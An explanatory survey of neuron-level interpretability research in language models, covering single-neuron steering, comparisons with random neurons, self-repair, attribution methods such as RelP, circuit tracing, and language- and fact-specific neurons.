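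When no neuron is pushed, the model identifies itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), it identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

The library used only one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the same prompt runs in a different batch, because tiny numerical differences can change which token the model picks. In a rerun of 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, 536 reproduced.

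These pushes are also much stronger than what most neurons normally add, which is a more basic limitation. The smallpox reply shows what adding a large amount of one write vector can cause, but not that the neuron helps the model talk about smallpox or affects the model's identity in ordinary use. The top-activating examples could provide evidence about the neuron's role in talking about smallpox, and ablating it on ordinary prompts could test both possibilities.

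### Comparing with random neurons

A large enough push to any neuron might disturb a reply, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with other neurons pushed equally hard. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) made this comparison in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, while trying to control how distant a chat character seemed. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, recorded Qwen3.5-4B's activations on both, and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most. They chose a neuron in layer 9 and pushed it with a vector 30% as long as the residual stream vector.

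Three language models rated the new replies for distance from 1 to 5 without knowing which neuron was involved.

| Condition | Average distance rating, across raters |
|---|---|
| No push | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Chosen neuron | 2.6 to 3.0 |

The chosen neuron has a real effect, but the most disruptive random neuron produced a rise 38 to 48% as large, depending on the rater. Someone who compared the chosen neuron only with the unsteered model would have attributed the whole rise to that neuron. When a person compared replies from the chosen and random neurons blind, the two replies in many pairs seemed about equally distant.

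The push also had side effects. When asked for 9 times 6, the character gave the answer in only one of three trials, compared with all three without the push, and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". At larger doses, replies became vaguer instead of colder. The same push made little difference on ordinary assistant tasks without the character.

Chawla and Dhiman also tried four single-neuron recipes from a public catalogue, and none produced the style they wanted. A neuron labelled "Partner" made the character insert words such as "partner", and one labelled "Sleepy" made it talk about sleep. These results show that a neuron's label is a poor guide to what steering it will do in a different setting. They do not show that the recipes fail at their original purpose, because Chawla and Dhiman tested them only for a new one.

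### When other components compensate

A neuron can be important even if ablating it changes the output very little, because later components may make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), researchers ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. When they ablated a middle layer, later components restored about 70% of the loss in the top token's score.

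Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. The amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes ablating a head raised the score.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from backup. Ablating a head usually reduces the length of the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

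Neurons can also offset part of an ablation's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this offset. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where the tested head mattered most, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

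Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated part, hiding almost all of the ablation's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". The gap between the two names' scores is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

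Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component that does nothing in the intact model can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects as an irrelevant one, so no score based only on these can distinguish them. They ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The same idea should apply to neurons, and redundancy within a group of neurons is a reason to ablate the whole group.

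Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on. In Gemma-2-9B-it, they found a neuron in layer 38 that works against the model's correct true-or-false answer even when nothing has been ablated, with a contribution of −2.1. As they weakened and then reversed the signal from the main neurons, this contribution rose to +3.9. The contribution of a component that switches on should stay level and then jump, but this neuron's changed almost linearly for doses between 1 and −1. Of 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. On this account, the apparent repair is mostly the loss of opposition that was already there.

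The evidence comes mainly from one task and from components whose write vectors involve words about truth or falsity, so it may not apply to every kind of self-repair. For the name task, Ahmad and colleagues report the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test. Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

### One direction, several effects

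Steering usually relies on the assumption that a direction has one meaning and that adding more of it strengthens the same effect. This follows from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. As a counterexample, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, and adding the vector at that strength produces only that task. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards one task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

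One objection is that Hewitt used training to find these vectors, and the directions a model uses by itself may have more consistent effects. Hewitt replies that nobody has clearly defined a natural direction, and that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between average activations on two kinds of text, are odd too. This reply is weaker for neurons, because their write vectors are part of the model. The experiments show that a direction's effect can change with its strength, but they don't show how often this happens with write vectors.

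Testing a neuron at one strength cannot establish what it does at another. The Neuron Persona Library keeps only the strongest coherent reply for each neuron and direction, so a neuron listed with one persona at a strength of 1.25 might produce a different one, or none, at 0.5.

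## Estimating which neurons matter and tracing how they connect

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. At ten runs a second, ablating them one at a time would take almost 13 hours for a single prompt, and testing each neuron separately at each of 20 token positions would take more than ten days. Attribution methods instead estimate the effect of every neuron from one or a few runs. Researchers use these estimates to shortlist neurons, then ablate or steer them to check their effects.

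Every attribution method needs a measure m of the output, such as the score of the token "Austin" or that score minus the score of "Dallas".

### Direct contribution

The simplest estimate counts only what a neuron itself adds to the final residual stream. If the neuron has activation a and write vector w, the token's row in the output matrix is e, and the final normalisation divides the stream by s, then

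direct contribution = a(e·w) / s

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2, e·w is 0.6 for "Austin", and s is 2. The neuron's direct contribution to the score of "Austin" is then 2 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.6.

For a neuron in the last layer, the direct contribution leaves out only the neuron's own effect on s. For an earlier neuron, it also leaves out how later blocks respond. Suppose a later gated neuron, B, has a gate reading equal to A's activation and an up reading equal to half of it. The readings are 2 and 1, so B's activation is SiLU(2) × 1, or about 1.76. If each unit of B's activation adds 1 to the score of "Austin", then setting A to zero lowers that score by 0.6 + 1.76 = 2.36, with s held fixed. A's direct contribution of 0.6 is only about a quarter of that drop.

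### Activation times gradient

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the output measure changes as the neuron's activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates what the neuron contributes by every route:

attribution = a × ∂m/∂a

One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping in the activation from another prompt x′ by multiplying each neuron's gradient by a(x′) − a(x) instead of a. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

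The method assumes that the output changes in a straight line, but B's activation is zero when A is zero and rises faster as A grows. At A's actual activation, the slope is 1.97, so the estimate for the route through B is 2 × 1.97 = 3.94, more than twice the true value of 1.76.

In large models, the errors can be large enough to make the estimates uninformative. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with real swaps on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimates and the real effects was 0.006, about what a random ranking would give.

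### Integrated gradients

A better estimate averages the slope over the whole range between a baseline a′ (zero, or the activation on another prompt) and the actual activation:

attribution = (a − a′) × the average of ∂m/∂a at a′ + (i/n)(a − a′), for i = 1 to n

When only one neuron varies, this approaches the exact effect as the number of steps n grows, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. It requires a backward pass for every step. With ten steps, the number Arora and colleagues used, the estimate for neuron A is 2.56, which is still slightly too high.

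### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) still uses a single backward pass, but runs it through a simplified copy of the model. Like the R-lens, it holds the factor SiLU(z)/z and the normalisation divisors constant, and halves the credit that passes through the gate and up readings. It also holds constant the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other position. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model's output stays the same.

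For neuron B, the fixed factor is SiLU(2)/2, or 0.88, so its activation becomes 0.88 × gate × up. The slope with respect to A is 0.88 × (1 + 1) = 1.76. RelP halves the slope to 0.88 and multiplies it by A's activation of 2, giving the correct answer, 1.76.

| Method | Estimated effect of neuron A on "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Actually setting A to zero | 2.36 |
| Direct contribution | 0.60 |
| Activation times gradient | 4.54 |
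| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 2.56 |
| RelP | 2.36 |

As in the R-lens, the halving keeps a gated neuron's contribution from counting twice. Without it, a route through three gated neurons in a row would count eight times. The halving makes the attributions across a layer's residual stream add up to the output score.

RelP looks accurate in this example because all of B's input comes from A. If B's up reading came from a third neuron, C, RelP would assign 0.88 each to A and C, although setting either one to zero would remove the full 1.76. Splitting the credit is a reasonable convention, but it understates the effect of ablating either neuron alone.

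RelP's correlation with real swaps was 0.956 on the GPT-2 Large test where attribution patching scored 0.006. It also did better than attribution patching across the other models tested, including two Qwen2 models and Gemma 2 2B, though the gains for attention outputs were smaller. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on a public benchmark whose units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, where it did no better than a version of attribution patching. Both had an average error of 0.08, slightly below the 0.10 of the better version of integrated gradients.

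### Seeing attribution on a live prompt

Several interfaces show attribution for text that the user types in. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents one from Meta. The interface draws the model as a grid of token positions and layers, and shows only the connections that mattered for the chosen prediction. Users can click on an MLP block to see which neurons contributed most to its output, which may not be the most active ones, and click on a neuron to see the tokens it promotes and suppresses.

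For a sentence about a war that began in 1732, the tool showed that an MLP block in layer 10 of OPT-125m promotes numbers above 32, which leads the model to predict that the war ended after it began. Tufanov and colleagues report that their method for finding the important connections is about 100 times faster than typical methods based on swapping activations. They tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

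In March 2024, InfoQ (2024) reported the release of OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which helps users investigate questions such as why a model chose one token over another or why an attention head attends to a particular token. It lists the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features that contributed, with automatic descriptions of what activates them, and traces the connections between them. Users can then change a component and see how the output changes, without writing code. The demonstration uses GPT-2 small on the name task, and the software OpenAI published with the debugger runs GPT-2 models.

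Transluce's Monitor, from October 2024, does something similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Transluce's descriptions of the model's neurons. It can rank neurons by activation or by their attribution to a chosen token, and a language model groups those with related descriptions. In its best-known case, the model claims that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Monitor found active groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.8 if the numbers are read as dates or verses. Switching off such neurons led the model to answer correctly.

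There is better evidence for the correction than for the explanation that the model confuses decimals with scripture. Transluce's "bible" neurons also fire on text unrelated to the Bible, so they may respond to numbered pairs in general.

### Testing a set of neurons as a circuit

A ranked list of neurons does not show whether the top ones are enough to produce the behaviour. Two measures test this. Let m(M) be the output measure for the intact model, m(∅) its value when every unit of the kind under study is set to its average, and m(C) its value when only the circuit's units keep their real activations. Then

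faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but replaces m(C) with the value of m when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot perform the task without it.

Suppose the right verb leads the wrong one by 4 points in the intact model and by 0.5 when all neurons are set to their averages. If the lead is 3.65 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. If the lead is 0.85 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. A circuit could have good faithfulness but poor completeness if the model has a backup elsewhere.

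### The agreement test

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., ICML 2026) used these measures to reopen the question of whether neurons are suitable units for circuits. The main test was whether Llama-3.1-8B picks a verb that agrees with the subject in four kinds of sentence.

| Sentence opening | Verb | Altered opening | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
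| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, the researchers computed attributions on 300 pairs, took the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and for several kinds of unit. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

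They first found that circuits made of neuron activations are about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the MLP blocks' outputs, which earlier work had used to represent neurons. This is probably because the activations, unlike the outputs, lie along privileged axes. A neuron's contribution is one number before the block's last matrix, which spreads it over as many as 4,096 numbers. Keeping that contribution intact therefore takes one unit in a circuit of activations and might take thousands in a circuit of outputs. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for activations varied more and included more extreme values, so the top few covered more of the total effect. The top-scoring activations also came from all depths of the model, while the top-scoring block outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

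With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Switching to RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons, at most 0.04% of those in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the researchers used zero as the baseline instead of altered sentences, which matters because ordinary text rarely comes with a matching counterpart. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of block outputs, and close in size to circuits of autoencoder features.

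The comparison favors autoencoders in one respect. An autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations exactly, and the test let a circuit include the leftover error as a single unit, although that error may contain many different things. But in an earlier study of Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They also used RelP, so the attribution method does not explain the difference. They treated MLP outputs as neurons, which probably explains some of it, and the much smaller model, which has no gated neurons, may explain some as well. Tests on more than agreement are needed to determine whether small neuron circuits are typical of modern models or specific to a few.

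### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were mostly in middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. At "cars", where the model must choose the verb, they were mostly in the last few layers and tracked the form of the verb.

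Neuron 4140 of layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs". Its automatic description mentions words for "qualities or categories" but not plurals. The researchers found the pattern by reading the top-activating examples. Attribution had already narrowed the search to a few hundred neurons, so it was practical to read their examples by hand.

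### Edges between neurons

A circuit also needs edges, which record how much one neuron drives another. For a source neuron with activation a and a later target neuron with activation b, the RelP edge weight is

edge = a × ∂b/∂a

with the gradient again taken through the simplified model. Blocking the gradient at the MLP blocks in between leaves the direct effect. To express an edge in terms of the output, Arora and colleagues divide it by b and multiply by the target's own attribution. If the source accounts for −0.5 of an activation of −2, and the target's attribution is 1.2, then 0.3 points of the output flow along that edge. Dividing by b also removes the arbitrary sign of the target's activation.

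They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and kept the strongest edges. They then removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Direct RelP edges gave better circuits than integrated gradients or edges that include indirect effects, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. That is at least 20% of the possible edges, although the paper gives the figure as 10%.

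This is much weaker evidence than the result for the neurons. A circuit with 100,000 edges is far from sparse. The evaluation also appears to set whole neurons to their averages without changing individual edges, so it tests the edges only through which neurons they keep in the circuit.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP blocks, to find signs of these two steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

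The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest token scores and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. They removed 12 neurons that appeared at many positions in every task and so seemed to carry no specific information. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups in the Claude study.

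| Group | Neurons | Examples from their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One is about words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "State". The changes mostly made sense. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

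Finding the same two steps in a different model, with different units, is good evidence that the two-step account is right. The evidence for the individual groups is weaker, because the people who chose the neurons already knew the six groups from the Claude study, and a neuron that responds mainly to Houston counts as "Dallas". Multiplying by −4 also reverses and quadruples a neuron's contribution, a much larger change than ablating it.

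The most convincing result concerns neuron 8079 of layer 23, which had the highest attribution in the "Say a capital" group. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. Scaling this one neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The result is convincing because the factors are moderate and the researchers did not pick the questions one by one.

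### Addition and antonyms

The researchers also traced 10,000 addition problems, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose attribution separates problems with answers ending in that digit from the rest. They scored each neuron by the chance that its attribution is higher on a random problem from the first group than on a random problem from the second, where 50% means no relation. For every digit, at least one neuron scored 90% or more, or 10% or less.

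They ran the same search for the remainder after dividing by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, the best neurons stayed between 40% and 60%, so it is unlikely that the last-digit neurons turned up merely because the search covered so many candidates. The descriptions of the last-digit neurons again failed to capture their role. A neuron for answers ending in 7 had a description about years, with 2017 and 1797 as examples.

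In a third task, the model had to give the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of the traced neurons were specific to a language, and tens were specific to a word such as "hot" or to a quality such as temperature. But no single neuron represented the idea of an opposite, and none controlled the output language on its own.

### Grouping and describing circuits automatically

Picking 23 neurons by hand from 257 does not scale. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a system that traces the neurons with RelP, sorts them into groups and describes each group in words.

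ADAG describes a neuron with two lists of numbers for each prompt. The first holds the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each input token, and the second holds the neuron's contribution to each of the likely output tokens. Both are activation-times-gradient estimates computed through the RelP model. Unlike top-activating examples and the logit lens, they capture influences from distant parts of the text. In a test on web text, the eight preceding tokens explained well what drives a neuron only in the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction.

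To compare two neurons, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If the inputs match closely (p = 0.9) but the outputs barely match (q = 0.1), the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons with opposite effects on the output get a similarity of zero, so the system tends to keep them apart. It averages the similarities over prompts, then groups the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm.

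On the capitals questions, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs when standard clustering methods were applied to the raw lists. The groups are still not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

To describe groups, ADAG adapts the method of explaining, simulating and scoring. It writes one description of what drives a group and another of what the group promotes, and keeps the best of 20 attempts at each. Arora and colleagues compared its descriptions with those an expert wrote for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit.

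| Description of | Expert's average score | ADAG's average score |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

ADAG did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs, though it had the advantage of picking its best attempt using the same score the table reports.

Ablating the groups is a stronger test because it does not depend on a simulator. With nothing ablated, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Ablating most of the other groups made little difference.

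The model tends to answer "Georgia" to another question, whose correct answer is Atlanta. Ablating most of the groups of neurons did not change this, but ablating one labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, at 43.6%. The label therefore predicted an error and how to correct it. The researchers also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect how often the model gives harmful medical advice.

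The faster implementation traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs. The researchers also ran it on Qwen3-32B. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the medical advice.

### What the tracing leaves out

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Grouping the neurons helps, but 64 groups with two descriptions each are still a lot to read for a question with a one-word answer.

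The choice of output measure can also hide important neurons. Suppose the measure is the sum of the five highest scores, and "Austin" and "Texas" are both in the top five. A neuron that adds 1 to "Austin" and subtracts 1 from "Texas" then has an attribution of zero, even though it has a large effect on the answer. The agreement test avoids this by using the difference between the two verbs' scores.

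The most serious omission is attention. Both systems treat the attention weights as fixed, so the backward pass traces the information a head moves but not what made the head attend where it did. Suppose a neuron marks "Dallas" as a place name, and a head at the end of the prompt attends to "Dallas" because of that mark. Without the neuron, the head might attend elsewhere and the answer might change completely, yet RelP gives the neuron an attribution of zero if marking the word is all it does. The faithfulness scores do not make up for this, because the agreement test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running. A circuit of 200 neurons therefore covers only the MLP part of the mechanism and excludes the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

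## Finding groups of neurons that work together

Attribution ranks neurons for one prompt or one task. A group of neurons that matter together on many prompts is a better candidate for a reusable part of the model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The results suggest that ablating all six usually changes the prediction drastically but ablating any one makes almost no difference, so a search that ablates neurons one at a time could miss the whole group.

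Researchers have looked for groups of neurons by comparing their activity on different kinds of text, training small classifiers, starting from a task, and clustering neurons that matter on the same prompts.

### Comparing activity across languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active mainly in one human language. They ran LLaMA-2 and other models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded how often each neuron was active. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, and q_k is p_k divided by the sum of these shares over all languages, then the neuron's language activation probability entropy is

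LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k

The entropy is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language, and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. The table shows four invented neurons and three languages.

| French | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 |

The neuron in the last row is almost never active, yet it has the same LAPE as the neuron in the first row. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and also required each to be active often enough in at least one language, which for LLaMA-2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of the tokens. This method cannot find a neuron that responds to one French word, because that neuron is inactive on most French text. For gated neurons, they counted a positive gate reading as active, which ignores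 the up reading and therefore the sign of the activation.

In LLaMA-2 70B they found about 23,000 such neurons, mostly in the first few and last few layers. English had only 836, and the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000 each. They then ablated the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to translated questions from 1 to 10.

| Neurons ablated | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
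|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But ablating the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as ablating the French neurons did, so "specific to French" is too strong a description. The definition allows this because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to each if its LAPE is low enough. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the results also depend heavily on the thresholds. The measure is still used, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

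### Programming languages and the question of specificity

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried LAPE on five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, but it worked badly. Ablating the neurons it picked out for Java slightly improved the model's Java, and ablating those for JavaScript improved its JavaScript. Programming languages share features such as loops and operators, which may explain why neuron activity alone separates them poorly.

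They replaced LAPE with a score that also uses gradients. For each language, it averages

|a| × |∂L/∂a|

over samples of code, where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction error. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other language and is among the highest overall. The table shows the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of the model's three attempts passed all the tests.

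| Units ablated | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Java, by LAPE | 1,693 | 45.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| Shared, by LAPE | 14,304 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python, by gradient score | 4,656 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Go, by gradient score | 315 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Shared, by gradient score | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
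| Random | 12,087 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

Ablating the units that all five languages share, about 1% of the total, ended the model's ability to write working code. Yin and colleagues conclude that these units encode universal programming constructs. This is much less convincing given the random row, where ablating 12,087 units chosen at random already cut the scores by 54 to 77%. Most of the damage from ablating a shared set of that size may therefore have little to do with which units it contains.

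The tests also cover only code. A unit that is active and influential in all five programming languages may be equally important for English. An ablation that leaves the model unable to write anything would also produce the same row of zeros. Showing that the shared units are specific to programming would require a non-coding task that the model still does well after the ablation.

The Go units come much closer to passing such a test. Ablating 315 of them reduced the Go score by 88%, compared with 5% for 315 random units. Ablating the 315 Go units also left the Java and Python scores almost unchanged, though the C++ score fell by 19%. The Python units are less specific, since ablating them reduced the JavaScript score nearly as much as the Python score. The units in this study include parts of attention blocks as well as MLP neurons, so the 1% is a share of about 1.4 million units, not of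 the model's 458,752 neurons.

Even if ablating a group of neurons does more harm than ablating random ones, the group may matter for only part of what its name suggests. When Liu and colleagues ablated their 4,157 story neurons in the same model, ratings of how well its stories sequenced events fell by 0.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.09 when they ablated the same number of random neurons. But on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, ablating the story neurons did no more harm than ablating random ones.

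### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success says little about which neurons carry the information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead allowed each probe to use at most k neurons. It predicts that the property is present when

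c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_k a_k + b > 0

where the a's are the chosen neurons' activations, and training sets the weights c and the constant b. With k = 1, the search finds the single neuron that best indicates the property.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 14,336 neurons contains about 490 billion possible sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the property. For small k, they used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set among those left. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k neurons remained.

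"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as being in French or being Go code, had a neuron that seemed almost dedicated to them. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model increased the prediction error on French text by 8%, but ablating a French neuron in the largest increased it by only 0.2%. The larger model may spread its processing of French over more neurons, in which case we learn little about how it handles French from finding one neuron that reliably indicates it.

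Detecting phrases such as "social security" took several neurons. The researchers found three in the same layer that responded to this phrase but mostly not to either word in other phrases. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on a different unrelated phrase, for which the other two have an activation of 0. The three activations add up to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each unrelated phrase, so a threshold of 4 separates them. In the actual model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from other text almost perfectly. This kind of coding is expected under the superposition hypothesis, and studying one neuron at a time would not reveal it.

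Probes find correlations, which depend on the text used for comparison. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to lower the score. A sparse probe can also miss a neuron that carries the same information as one already selected, because adding it does not improve the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again.

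### Neurons for facts

Another approach is to start from something the model can do and look for the neurons responsible. The best-known example is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer.

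Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording instead of the fact. To remove them, the researchers wrote each fact in about nine ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most versions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts of different types shared 0.09.

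Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them increased it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. The researchers also tried to change the facts BERT had stored by editing the write vectors of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding a multiple of the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's first choice 34% of the time, but never did when they edited random neurons.

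The method largely determined the figure of about four neurons per fact in BERT, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each type of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The ablation results suggest that much of the mechanism is outside these neurons. A 29% reduction might take the right answer's probability from 60% to 43%, which would often leave it in first place.

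Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, showed that the same procedure finds neurons for grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Ablating the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, and also "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

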